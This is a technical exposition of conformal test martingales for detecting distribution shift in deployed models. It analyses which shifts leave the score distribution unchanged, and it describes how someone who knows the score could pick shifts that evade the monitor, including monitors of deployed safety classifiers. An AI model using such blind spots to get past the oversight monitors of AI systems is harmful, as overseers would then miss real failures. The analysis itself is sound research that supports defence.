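How much accuracy can change depends on the number of labels, K. If the model gives the true label more than half the probability, no other label can have a higher probability, so the prediction is right. If it gives the true label less than 1/K, some other label must have more than 1/K, so the prediction is wrong. The prediction can be either right or wrong only when the true label's probability is between 1/K and 1/2.

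With two labels, this range is the single point 1/2. The prediction is then wrong whenever the score is above 0.5, so a shift that preserves the score distribution also preserves the error rate, apart from exact ties. With three labels, the range runs from 1/3 to 1/2, which includes all the customer messages, at 0.4. If a classifier with ten labels gives the true label more than 0.5 for 80 per cent of examples, between 0.1 and 0.5 for 12 per cent, and less than 0.1 for 8 per cent, its accuracy must lie between 80 and 92 per cent. A shift that preserves the scores can move the accuracy anywhere within that band, provided the model gives suitable probabilities to some inputs. A very confident classifier has few examples in the middle range, so such a shift can lower its accuracy only slightly.

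With two labels, the score determines both of the model's probabilities but not which label has which probability. With more than two labels, it determines only one of the probabilities. The table lists the consequences when the model and threshold are fixed.

| Quantity | Two labels | Three or more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | Fixed | Fixed |
| Average log loss | Fixed | Fixed |
| Error rate | Fixed | Can change |
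| Size of the prediction sets | Fixed | Can change |
| Model's top probability | Fixed | Can change |
| Coverage within one class | Can change | Can change |
| Share of correct calls for one class | Can change | Can change |

### Every label flips while the monitor ignores labels

A monitor without true labels can use the classifier's confidence as its score. Hallberg Szabadváry uses the top probability this way in an image experiment. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of these scores, however the labels change.

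Suppose the clinic's model is again used on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and a software update swaps the 0s and 1s that record the diagnosis. The model's inputs and outputs don't change, so the top probability has the same distribution as before, but accuracy measured against the records falls from 84 to 16 per cent. Randomly flipping 30 per cent of the labels instead would also go undetected, and would reduce accuracy to 64 per cent.

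A martingale that uses the label-based score would detect the full flip quickly. Each patient's score s becomes 1 − s, because the probability that belonged to the true label now belongs to the false one. The share of scores above 0.5 rises from 16 to 84 per cent, and the share above 0.9 from 2 to 46 per cent. In a typical run after a long stretch of old data, a bettor who knew the best bet would multiply her wealth by about 7.4 per patient and pass 100 at the third patient. The simple betting function 0.5 p^(−0.5) would multiply it by about 4.1 per patient, so a bettor who used it and started afresh at the flip would typically pass 100 at the fourth.

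With two labels, the monitor that ignores labels can't make up for this loss by detecting changes that the label-using monitor misses. The top probability is the larger of s and 1 − s, where s is the label-using score, so any change in the distribution of the top probability also changes the distribution of s. With three or more labels, each monitor can detect changes that the other misses. The customer messages had the same label-using score throughout, but their top probability rose from 0.4 to 0.6, which a monitor of top probabilities would detect.

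In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry warns that even the most efficient predictive model may fail to reveal "semantic inversions" that follow its level sets, which are groups of examples with equal scores. The label flip is the simplest case, because each input keeps its score while its meaning is reversed.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried a similar relabelling on real data using TabPFN, a classifier that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Their detector, which is not a conformal martingale, briefly retrains the model's last stage to contradict its own predictions on a new, unlabelled batch while staying correct on a small labelled sample of old data. If the model can do both easily, the detector treats the new batch as different from the old data.

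The researchers permuted the class labels of the new batches and left the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on ten datasets. They measured detection by the probability that the detector ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. On nine datasets, this probability stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On Covertype, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79. The researchers attribute this rise to their sampling by class, which slightly altered the inputs.

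When the class frequencies changed instead, accuracy barely moved, but the detection figure was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets, because a different mix of classes usually brings a different mix of inputs. The change went undetected on two datasets whose classes have very similar inputs. The clinic's inputs also move a long way in the epidemic, from an average of −0.8 to +0.8, but a symmetric score misses this because it discards the direction of the movement. A monitor that counted predictions of illness would detect the shift immediately.

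*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that, in two application areas, changing only the relation between inputs and labels left every indicator exactly unchanged in every time window. Indicators computed without labels cannot change when the inputs stay the same, so the experiment verifies the software more than it tests a hypothesis. The paper cites Hallberg Szabadváry's work on conformal blindness for this limitation. His definition covers this case, although in his own worked example the inputs change and their relation to the labels stays fixed.

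Real changes in meaning often come with some change in the inputs, as the Covertype result suggests, so a label-free monitor may detect them indirectly. It cannot detect a change in the right answers if the mix of inputs stays the same. The safety-classifier monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* also ranks the classifiers' scores. If a company widened its definition of a harmful request while users went on sending the same mix of requests, those ranks would not change.

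### Forecast errors change sign

When the score is absolute error, a conformal martingale can miss a change in a forecast's errors from all positive to all negative. Suppose a hospital forecasts how many beds it will need each day. At first it always needs more than the forecast, by 5, 10 or 15 beds with equal probability. After the change it always needs fewer, by the same amounts with the same probabilities.

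| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual need minus forecast | +5, +10, +15 | −5, −10, −15 |
| Absolute error | 5, 10, 15 | 5, 10, 15 |
| Average error | +10 | −10 |
| Days within 10 beds of the forecast | 67% | 67% |
| Days needing more than 10 extra beds | 33% | 0% |
| Days needing more than 10 fewer beds | 0% | 33% |

The average absolute error, the average squared error, and the coverage of an interval centered on the forecast stay the same, but the coverage of a one-sided bound changes. A manager who always kept 10 more beds than forecast would run short on a third of days before the change. After it, the manager would never run short but would have at least 15 empty beds every day.

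Hallberg Szabadváry constructs a continuous version in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots*. The inputs and labels have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so the best prediction is 0.8 times the input, with a typical error of 0.6. The score is the true probability density of the label given the input, which depends only on the size of the error. One of his target distributions moves the input's mean to 9 and the label's mean to −2. On a stream from that target, the martingale's wealth exceeded the largest number the computer's number format could hold, about 10^308.

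He then generated a stream that keeps the old score distribution but otherwise stays as close as possible to the target. For each example he drew the input from the target, the size of the error from the old distribution, and the sign of the error using the target's probability of each sign at that size. The martingale raised no alarm on this stream, although under his formula the share of labels below the prediction rises from half to about 98 per cent after the change.

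The model's typical error is still 0.6, but almost all of its errors are now in the same direction. Subtracting about 0.48 from every prediction would reduce the typical error to 0.36. A stable score distribution shows that the old model's errors are as large as before, but a better model may have become possible.

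## A mean shift along the regression line

Some invisible shifts move the data very far without harming the forecaster. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, January 2026) constructs one. A forecaster predicts a number y from a number x. She believes that the pairs follow a bivariate Gaussian distribution with parameters she knows, and she is right until the shift. She uses conformal prediction in case her belief is wrong, and she runs a conformal martingale on the same scores.

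The score is the density of y given x under the model. It is the best possible score for prediction because the labels with the highest density form the shortest sets that reach a given coverage. Hallberg Szabadváry calls it an oracle because it requires knowing the true distribution. Ordinary examples have high density, so the p-value here is small when the density is low.

### The invisible line

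If the pairs are Gaussian, then y at a given x has a normal distribution with

mean = μY + ρ (σY/σX)(x − μX) and variance = (1 − ρ²) σY²,

where μX and μY are the means, σX and σY the standard deviations, and ρ the correlation. Plotted against x, this mean is the regression line of y on x. The paper also writes ρ in the covariance matrix, where the covariance ρσXσY belongs. The two agree when both variances are 1, as they are in the simulations.

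The variance is the same at every x, so the density depends only on how far y lies above or below the line. The score distribution therefore stays the same if the new pairs scatter around the old line as the old ones did. To ensure this, Hallberg Szabadváry requires the mean and variance of y given x to be the same before and after the change. If the covariance matrix stays fixed, so do the variance and the slope of the line. Its height stays the same if

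change in μY = ρ (σY/σX) × change in μX.

The mean can therefore move any distance along the regression line without being detected. With this covariance, any movement off the line is detectable, because it makes the errors larger on the whole.

With unit variances and a correlation of 0.5, the regression line is y = 0.5x, while the long axis of the cloud of points is y = x. Shifting the mean to (2, 2) follows the long axis but ends one unit above the regression line, so it is detectable. Shifting the mean to (20, 10) is undetectable because it ends on the regression line.

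The covariance can also change. The data follow y = 0.5x plus independent noise, and only the noise affects the score, so x can have any distribution. If the standard deviation of x tripled, the variance of y would rise to 3 and the correlation to 0.87, but the scores would not change. The values of x could even drift or depend on one another, as long as the noise stayed independent of them.

### Two moves of the mean

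Hallberg Szabadváry simulated both moves. Each stream had 10,000 examples with mean (0, 0) followed by 10,000 with the new mean, and the bettor used the Simple Jumper. After the move to (2, 2), the p-values were far from uniform and the wealth finished above 10^255. After the move to (20, 10), the new points did not overlap with the old ones at all, but the p-values were almost perfectly uniform and the wealth kept falling.

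The bettor's wealth normally falls when p-values are uniform. Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper on a million simulated uniform p-values and found that wealth declined steadily to a median final value of 10^−1720. At that rate, the bettor would have about 10^−17 left when the change came. After the move to (2, 2), she would need about 400 examples to recover her losses and reach a threshold of 100. After the move to (20, 10), her wealth would keep falling to about 10^−34.

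The simulations also tracked the prediction intervals. After the move to (2, 2), the intervals became clearly wider but still fell short of their target coverage. After the move to (20, 10), they kept their coverage and average width. The last three rows of the table give the figures that the Gaussian formulas imply for 90 per cent intervals.

| | Move to (2, 2) | Move to (20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
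| Distance moved by the mean | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| Height of the new mean above the old line | 1 | 0 |
| Final wealth | Above 10^255 | Below 1 and falling |
| Coverage just after the change | 69% | 90% |
| Interval at the end of the stream | Prediction ± 1.84 | Prediction ± 1.42 |
| Coverage at the end of the stream | 83% | 90% |

The intervals widen after the move to (2, 2) because the forecaster keeps adding new scores to her record, and the larger errors raise her threshold.

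### Why the forecasts survive

The move to (20, 10) is a covariate shift. Because y is still 0.5x plus the same noise, the forecaster's formula gives the right answer at x = 20, a value she had never seen. A dispatcher who predicts taxi fares from distance would be in the same position if her customers began taking much longer trips at the same rates.

Hallberg Szabadváry regards this as a paradox, because the uniform p-values that prevent the martingale from detecting the shift also keep the prediction sets valid. He infers that conformal martingales detect only shifts that disturb the p-values and, by extension, the prediction guarantees. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that invisible shifts leave predictive systems vulnerable. His example shows that a huge shift can go undetected, but not that the shift does any damage.

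Here the intervals have the right coverage at every x, which is stronger than the usual guarantee of coverage on average. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) calls a score pivotal if its distribution does not depend on x. It proves that, for independent draws from one distribution, prediction sets with a single threshold have the right coverage at almost every x exactly when the score is pivotal. The forecaster's score is pivotal because the noise has the same spread at every x.

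Most covariate shifts are more harmful than this one. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two groups of inputs, one with much smaller scores than the other. If the group with larger scores becomes more common, the old threshold is too strict and coverage falls. Coverage would also fall in the Gaussian example if the noise were twice as large around x = 20. Even the highest density there would be only half the old maximum, so every new score would fall among the lowest 24 per cent of old ones. The 90 per cent sets would cover only 75 per cent of the new examples, and the martingale would soon detect the change.

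### A reversed relation with the same scores

The two conditions in the derivation are sufficient for an invisible shift but not necessary. With the same score, a Gaussian shift can reverse the relation between x and y and remain invisible.

Suppose both means stay at 0 and the variance of x stays at 1, but the variance of y falls to 0.25 and the correlation changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The covariance is then −0.25, so the forecast error y − 0.5x has variance 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, as before. The errors are still normal with mean 0, so the score distribution is the same.

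The forecaster still expects y to rise with x, although y now falls as x rises. At x = 2 she predicts 1, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.42 to 2.42, but the true values centre on −0.5 and only 43 per cent fall inside the interval. At x = 0 the interval contains 99.9 per cent of the true values. Average coverage is still 90 per cent, but the score is no longer pivotal. An updated model would halve the typical error, from 0.87 to 0.43. The martingale behaves as it does after the move to (20, 10), so the forecaster cannot use it to tell the two changes apart.

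### Scores for predicting and scores for detecting

Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that a score can be ideal for prediction yet unable to detect a given change. He notes that a score based on distance from the old mean would have detected the move to (20, 10).

The best score for detecting a known change is the likelihood ratio, the density after the change divided by the density before it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove this in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* for tests that use a single conformal p-value. When the newest example comes from the new distribution, no other score gives that example a higher expected rank, and no other such test with the same false-alarm rate detects the change more often.

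For the move to (20, 10), the likelihood ratio is e^(20x − 200). It depends only on x because the distribution of y given x does not change. The best detector therefore ranks examples by x and ignores y. However, x alone is useless as a score for prediction because it is the same for every candidate y. The predictive score depends only on the distance between y and the line.

*Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025) derives an exact formula for how far a p-value departs from uniformity, given the set of scores seen so far. The departure depends on the density ratio of the scores. For the predictive score this ratio is 1 everywhere, so the departure is zero. If x were the score instead, the first new example would be far above all 10,000 old ones, which lie mostly between −4 and 4. Its p-value would be below 0.0001, and the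 betting function 0.5 p^(−0.5) would multiply the bettor's wealth by at least 50 in a single step.

Real data can show the same contrast. In the wine experiments of Vovk and colleagues, one score was the distance from a wine's chemical measurements to those of the nearest wine in the training set, which uses neither the quality grade nor any prediction. In 1,000 simulations that switched to red wine after 1,000 white wines, this score detected the change after a median of 29 examples. The fastest score based on prediction errors, the signed error of a neural network, took a median of 55 examples, and the absolute error of a support vector regression took 720.

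The forecaster's score performed very well after the move to (2, 2), so a good predictive score can also be a good detector. The operator must know the new distribution to use the likelihood-ratio score, and a score built for one change can miss another. Ranking examples by x, for instance, would not detect the reversed correlation, because the distribution of x does not change.

### A fitted model instead of the true density

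In practice, forecasters have to estimate their models. If a forecaster fits a straight line to examples from before the change and uses it at x = 20, any error in the slope adds an error 20 times as large to the prediction. The table shows the effect when the slope is wrong by one standard error, a typical amount. The last column gives the share of p-values below 0.1 just after the change, following a long record of old scores. This share would be 10 per cent if the p-values were uniform.

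| Training examples | Error of the fitted line at x = 20 | Share of p-values below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.73 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 11% |

With 100 training examples, a martingale would quickly detect the shift. With 10,000, the p-values are so close to uniform that it would probably not detect the shift within the next 10,000 examples, but the forecasts are also nearly as good as before the shift.

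This forecaster uses the right kind of model. A random forest averages the labels in its training data, so it can't predict a value higher than the largest of them, which is about 4 in a training set of 10,000 examples. Nearly all the labels after the shift lie between 7 and 13, so its errors would be far larger than any before the shift and would soon trigger an alarm.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, simulated a comparable shift, in which a model predicts sepsis risk from age and the patients become much older than those in its training data. Their martingale reweights past scores to adapt to mild covariate shifts, but it still raised an alarm at this one. This is not a clean test of extrapolation, because they describe sepsis risk as more variable in older patients, which would change the scores even if the model were perfect.

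Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that exact invisible shifts are rare for flexible models, but his Gaussian example can't test this because it doesn't use a flexible model. In *New Preprint*, a short announcement on his website, he presents the result as a proof of concept in one specific setting.

The arithmetic for fitted lines suggests that a shift far outside the training data will seldom be completely undetectable, but smaller shifts can be nearly so. If the mean of x moved to 1, and y moved with it along the line, a line fitted to 10,000 examples would typically be off by about 0.01 there, compared with noise of 0.87. The p-values would not be exactly uniform, but even a bettor who knew the best bet would need more than a hundred million examples to reach a threshold of 100.

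## How much of a shift the score hides

Many shifts are only partly visible in the distribution of the scores. The size of a shift, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is exactly the sum of a visible part, which appears in the score distribution, and a hidden part, which does not. The visible part determines how long even the best bettor must wait for an alarm.

### Divergence as a rate of winning

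If a bettor sees the data themselves and knows both the old and new distributions, her best bet multiplies her wealth by the likelihood ratio of each example. The divergence of the new distribution from the old, measured in nats, is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over examples from the new distribution. If the divergence is D nats, her wealth grows by a factor of about e^D per example in a typical run, so at 0.69 nats it roughly doubles with each example. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

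In the temperature forecast example, with the absolute error as the score, suppose the errors shift all the way to the distribution the adversary originally wanted.

| Forecast error | Old probability | New probability | Ratio, new to old | Ratio for the score | Ratio among equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.88 |
| +3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.6 | 1.50 |
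| −3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.50 |

Weighting the logarithm of each ratio by the new probability gives a divergence of 0.348 nats. The bettor's wealth grows by about 42 per cent with each example and passes 100 after about 13 examples.

Divergence depends on direction. The divergence of the old distribution from the new, which inverts the ratios and averages over old examples, is 0.432 nats here.

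### The chain rule

Each full ratio in the table is the product of the two columns to its right. Errors of size 3 rise from 50 to 80 per cent of the total, so their score ratio is 1.6. Among these errors, the share that are positive rises from 50 to 75 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. The full ratio for an error of +3 is therefore 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4.

The same factoring works for any fixed score. The probability of an example is the probability of its score times the probability of that example among all those with the same score. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so averaging the logarithms splits the divergence in two:

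divergence of the shift = divergence between the score distributions + average divergence among examples with equal scores.

This identity is the chain rule for divergence. The first term on the right is the visible part and the second is the hidden part. Each is a divergence or an average of divergences, so neither can be negative. A score can therefore never make a shift look larger than it is. For the forecast errors, the visible part is 0.193 nats and the hidden part is 0.155 nats. A bettor who sees only the scores therefore needs about 24 examples to pass 100, compared with 13 for a bettor who sees the full examples.

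If the data are independent and the score is fixed, the visible part of an invisible shift is zero, and its hidden part can be any size, even infinite.

### The closest invisible distribution

In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots*, Hallberg Szabadváry uses the chain rule to prove that the adversary's formula gives the closest invisible distribution to any target. Let p be the old density and t the density of some target distribution, and let p_S and t_S be the densities of the score A under each. The formula is then

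q*(z) = t(z) × p_S(A(z)) / t_S(A(z)).

Dividing t(z) by t_S(A(z)) gives the target's distribution over examples with score A(z), and multiplying by p_S(A(z)) restores that score's original frequency.

The proof applies the chain rule to the divergence of any candidate from the target. Every candidate must have the old score distribution, so the divergence between the scores is the same for all of them. Only the divergence among examples with equal scores can vary. It is zero for exactly one distribution, the candidate that has the same mix of examples as the target at every score. The theorem assumes that the divergence of the old scores from the target's scores is finite, because otherwise every candidate is infinitely far from the target and none is closest.

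Hallberg Szabadváry also writes the split as a Pythagorean identity, with P for the old distribution, T for the target and Q* for the closest invisible one:

divergence of P from T = divergence of P from Q* + divergence of Q* from T.

The divergences between P, Q* and T add like squared distances in a right triangle with its right angle at Q*. P and Q* have the same score distribution, so the divergence between them is entirely hidden. Q* and T have the same mixture at every score, so the divergence between them is entirely visible. For the forecast errors, 0.432 = 0.209 + 0.223. This identity is a special case of a theorem that Imre Csiszár published in 1975.

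### Which direction governs the delay

The identity splits the divergence of the old distribution from the new, and Hallberg Szabadváry calls the term visible in the scores the detectable component. But a bettor wins on new examples, so the time she needs to detect the shift depends on the divergence in the other direction, of the new scores from the old.

The divergence between the old and new scores can be very different depending on its direction. Suppose 1 per cent of the old scores lay in some band, and after the change no score falls there, while the other scores keep their relative frequencies. The divergence of the old scores from the new is then infinite, because the new data cannot produce some of the old scores. But the divergence of the new scores from the old is only 0.01 nats. The best bet stakes nothing on the missing band and gains 1 per cent on every example, so the bettor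 needs about 460 examples to turn 1 into 100.

The chain rule holds in both directions, but the intermediate distribution it uses depends on the direction. For the divergence of new from old, that distribution has the new scores and the old mixture at each score. Using Q* instead would give 0.384 nats for the forecast errors, while the correct value is 0.348. The figures below are divergences of new from old unless stated otherwise.

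### The two Gaussian moves in nats

The split quantifies the two shifts in the mean from the previous section, where the score discards the value of x and the sign of the forecast error.

When a normal distribution moves by d standard deviations, the divergence is d²/2. In the move to (2, 2), x moves by two standard deviations, which contributes 2 nats. The mean forecast error moves from 0 to 1, or 1.15 standard deviations, which contributes 0.67 nats. The score captures only some of this 0.67, because part of the evidence is in the signs of the errors.

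| Divergence in nats | Move to (2, 2) | Move to (20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shift | 2.67 | 200 |
| Hidden in x | 2.00 | 200 |
| Hidden in the signs of the errors | 0.40 | 0 |
| Visible in the sizes of the errors | 0.26 | 0 |

The score hides nine tenths of the first shift, even though the martingale in Hallberg Szabadváry's simulation detected it easily. If a bettor had the full data and knew both distributions, her capital would typically pass 100 at the second example. With only the p-values, after a long record of old data, she would need about 18 examples, compared with 400 for the Simple Jumper.

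The move to (20, 10) is 75 times as large. A single example would typically multiply the full-data bettor's wealth by about 10^87, but the conformal bettor still gains nothing.

Both totals are the same in either direction because the covariance does not change. The visible part of the first move depends on the direction, and the divergence of the old scores from the new is 0.20 nats.

### Where the information goes

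Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that, with a long enough record of old data, a conformal martingale loses information only through the score, not by replacing scores with ranks.

As the number of old examples grows, the conformal p-value of a new example approaches the percentile of its score within the old score distribution, with ties broken at random. The divergence of this percentile from uniformity equals the divergence of the new scores from the old, which is at most the divergence of the new data from the old. This result is a data-processing inequality, a type of theorem showing that no calculation on data can make two distributions easier to tell apart.

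In the forecasting example, errors of size 3 get p-values below 0.5. After the shift, 80 per cent of p-values fall there. A martingale that bets 1.6 on the lower half and 0.4 on the upper half grows at 0.193 nats per example, which accounts for all of the shift that is visible through the score.

A score loses no information about a shift exactly when it determines the likelihood ratio, even if it doesn't equal the ratio. For the shift to (20, 10), using x as the score retains all 200 nats, while the predictive score retains none.

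Hallberg Szabadváry reaches the same conclusion from his formula. Suppose the score is the likelihood ratio t(z)/p(z). Every example with a score of 3 is three times as likely under the target as under the old distribution, so a score of 3 is also three times as frequent. The correction p_S/t_S is therefore 1/3 at that score, and multiplying the target's density by the correction gives back the old density. The closest invisible distribution to the target is therefore the old distribution, and the hidden part is zero. He links this to Hore and Ramdas's proof in *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) that likelihood-ratio scores give the most powerful conformal tests.

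### Shifts that are almost invisible

Exact cancellation is probably rare, so shifts with a very small visible part matter more in practice. Suppose that in the clinic example the measurements of ill patients centre on 1.05 instead of 1, so the model is slightly better at recognising illness than health. When the epidemic raises the share of ill patients from 10 to 90 per cent, the scores change a little. The whole shift has a divergence of 1.76 nats, and a bettor who counted ill patients would need to see about three patients to detect it. The visible part is about 0.0008 nats, so the best conformal bettor would need about 5,800 patients, and by then the model would have cleared more than 700 ill people.

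These waiting times follow from a classical limit on sequential tests, which Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in a general form in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. If a test raises a false alarm with probability at most α and is certain to detect the alternative eventually, its expected waiting time is at least log(1/α) divided by the divergence. The result is for independent observations from a single distribution, which is how the p-values behave after a change that follows a very long record. The likelihood-ratio bet gets closer to this limit as α shrinks.

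With a visible part of 0.001 nats and α = 0.01, the limit is 4.6/0.001, or about 4,600 examples. The standard deviation across runs would be about 3,000 examples. A normally distributed score has a visible part of this size when its mean moves by 0.045 standard deviations.

This is a best case, partly because the bettor must know the new score distribution. Agrawal and colleagues show that a test meant to detect every alternative, however close to no change, must take longer to detect some of the close ones. Its waiting time for these grows as log log(1/D)/D, where D is the divergence. The extra factor of log log(1/D) is small, rising only from 1.9 to 2.6 as D falls from a thousandth to a millionth.

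Second, the bettor needs a long record of old scores, because each new score joins the record against which she ranks later ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that after T old examples and r new ones, the p-values can differ from the ideal percentiles by at most about 2r/T, plus the sampling error in the old record. If the shift is small, the p-values then depart from uniformity by only T/(T + r) times as much as they did at first, and the best bettor's rate of winning is multiplied by the square of that factor. Her total winnings after r new examples are about D × Tr/(T + r) nats, which is always less than D × T.

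| Examples before the change | Examples needed after it, for 0.001 nats and α = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4,600 |
| 100,000 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 8,500 |
| 5,000 | 58,000 |
| 4,000 | No alarm in a typical run |

With 4,000 old examples, the typical bettor's wealth levels off at about 55, however long the monitor runs.

Third, the bettor must start with a wealth of 1 when the change happens. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a detector that does not know the date of the change needs a window of at least about (log T)/D examples to catch late changes reliably, where T is the number of examples before the change and D is the visible part of the shift. For a million old examples and a visible part of 0.001 nats, this is 13,800 examples. Their method starts a new bet at every step, so it must divide its initial stake among all possible dates. The bet that starts at the change needs to win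 about 24 nats to raise an alarm, which takes about 24,000 examples. Their theorems concern the limit of long records, so these figures are rough.

A simpler bettor might never detect the shift. By Vovk and colleagues' measurements, the Simple Jumper loses about 0.004 nats per example on uniform p-values. This is four times what the best bettor could win from such a shift, so the Simple Jumper's wealth would probably keep falling after the change.

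### Errors that keep their size and take one sign

Hallberg Szabadváry simulated three Gaussian examples in the same way. One is the earlier one in which forecast errors changed sign, with a correlation of 0.8 and a target mean of (9, −2). The other two have target means of (5, 5) and (10, 10).

The table gives the split for each target and the share of errors in the invisible stream that have the more common sign, all calculated from his formulas.

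| Target mean | Whole shift, nats | Visible part | Hidden part | Errors with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 13.9 | 0.8 | 13.1 | 85% |
| (10, 10) | 55.6 | 4.9 | 50.7 | 92% |
| (9, −2) | 158 | 117 | 41 | 98% |

In all three cases, the martingale detected the target stream and raised no alarm on the invisible one.

The score hides 94 per cent of the shift to the mean (5, 5), which lies close to the old regression line. The mean (9, −2) lies far below the line, so the score hides only a quarter of that shift. Most of each hidden part comes from x. The signs of the errors contribute at most 0.69 nats, because positive and negative errors were equally common before the change, and the largest possible change is for every error to have the same sign.

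This experiment confirms the formula in a case where every density is known. The sampling is exact, so estimation error cannot explain why the martingale fails to detect the shift.

### Letters with the confidence of digits

In the second experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a multiclass logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. It classified 92.6 per cent of the digits correctly. The score was the classifier's highest probability for any digit, and low confidence counted as strange. The target was EMNIST, a companion collection that includes handwritten letters.

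He compared a stream of further digits, a stream of unselected letters, and a stream in which he replaced each digit with a letter on which the classifier was about equally confident. The martingale detected the unselected letters quickly, with wealth growing exponentially. On the matched letters, it behaved as it did on digits, although every image was now an ordinary, undistorted letter.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the score is a single number, so many different images receive nearly the same score. The experiment shows, with real images and a trained model, that the data can therefore shift from one kind of object to another with little effect on the scores. The distribution of scores barely changed, and it reflected almost none of what distinguishes letters from digits.

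The match was approximate because it depended on the available letters, and the paper does not quantify the remaining difference between the score distributions. Its discussion also refers to altered digit images and calls the example exact for linear scores, which does not fit the experiment it reports.

Someone who knows the score and controls which examples reach the monitor could deliberately choose a shift of this kind. Hallberg Szabadváry describes this as an attack on the monitor rather than on the classifier's predictions. The unselected letters are a better model of an accidental shift, such as a sorting machine starting to receive the wrong forms, and the martingale detected them. But they are only one shift, tested with one weak classifier, so they don't show how often an undetectable shift would arise by accident.

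The score also ignored the labels. An alternative score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives the true label. A classifier that knows only digits gives a letter's true label no probability, so this score would be 1 for every letter, higher than for almost any digit. A martingale using it would probably raise an alarm within a few images if someone supplied the true labels, but the experiment did not include such a martingale.

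## What a quiet martingale says about a deployed model

If a martingale runs beside a deployed model for a year without raising an alarm, its operator can't conclude from this alone that the model works as well as it did at launch. The score distribution may have changed without triggering an alarm, and even an unchanged distribution would support only part of that conclusion.

### What unchanged scores protect

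Marginal coverage is the safest thing to infer from a quiet martingale, because it depends only on the scores. Small changes in the scores also have little effect on it. If the score is fixed, the examples are independent and the operator sets the threshold from old scores, coverage falls below its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the new example's score came from the old distribution, the usual coverage guarantee would hold. Replacing the old distribution with the real one changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance.

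Coverage can fall by as much as the bound allows. In the temperature forecast example, under the adversary's original target, the share of errors of size 1 falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The distance between the two score distributions is 0.3, and an interval of one degree either side of the forecast would lose exactly 30 percentage points of coverage.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2023) proves a more general bound that doesn't assume independence. Swapping the newest example with a past one shifts the distribution of the list of scores by some total variation distance, and coverage falls short of its target by at most the average of these distances over all past examples. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution and the bound is zero.

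By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a shift with a visible part of 0.001 nats can lower coverage by at most 2.2 points. The best bettor needs about 4,600 examples to detect such a shift, so shifts that take the best bettor very long to detect do little harm to coverage. A weaker bettor can miss more harmful shifts. The Simple Jumper would probably never detect a visible part below 0.004 nats, and a shift of that size could lower coverage by up to 4.5 points.

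Hidden shifts are harmless for a user who relies only on the prediction sets and cares only how often they are right over all examples, but most users want more than that. Hallberg Szabadváry comes close to calling hidden shifts harmless without this qualification when he links a quiet martingale to the validity of the prediction sets.

A doctor cares about coverage among patients with a fracture. If the sets miss the true label for 10 per cent of all patients and a fifth of patients have a fracture, the sets could miss up to half of the fractures without any change in the score distribution. In general, miscoverage within a group can rise to the total miscoverage divided by the group's share of the data. The score distribution can also stay the same while accuracy collapses (if there are three or more labels), prediction sets grow, positive predictions are right much less often, or forecast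 errors all fall on one side. In the epidemic that the clinic's monitor could barely detect, the detectable part of the shift was 0.0008 nats. Coverage could therefore fall by no more than two percentage points, but most of the patients whom the model cleared were ill.

### Three causes of silence

If something has changed and the martingale is still quiet, the reason may be the score, the date monitoring began, or the growing record of past scores.

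First, the shift may preserve the score distribution. More data will not help, and neither will a better bettor.

Second, the shift may have happened before monitoring began. A conformal martingale compares a stream only with its own past, not with the data on which the developers tested the model. If every monitored example comes from the new distribution, the stream is exchangeable, and the probability of an alarm is at most α no matter how badly the model performs.

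Third, the new scores may have diluted the evidence, as they did when red wine became the baseline. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

| Cause of silence | Did the score distribution change during monitoring? | Does a longer stream help? | Does a fixed reference set from before the shift help? |
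|---|---|---|---|
| The score hides the shift | No | No | No |
| The shift came before monitoring | No | No | Yes |
| Shifted scores dilute the evidence | Yes | Only up to a limit | Yes |

A fixed reference set removes the dilution, but its limited size can make small shifts undetectable. Shaer and colleagues estimate the old score distribution from the reference set and draw a confidence band around the estimate. Their bettor can expect to gain only when the average percentile of the new scores differs from one half by more than the width of the band. With 2,000 reference scores and 95 per cent confidence, the width is about 0.03, so normally distributed scores have to move by about 0.11 standard deviations. With 500 reference scores, they have to move by about 0.22.

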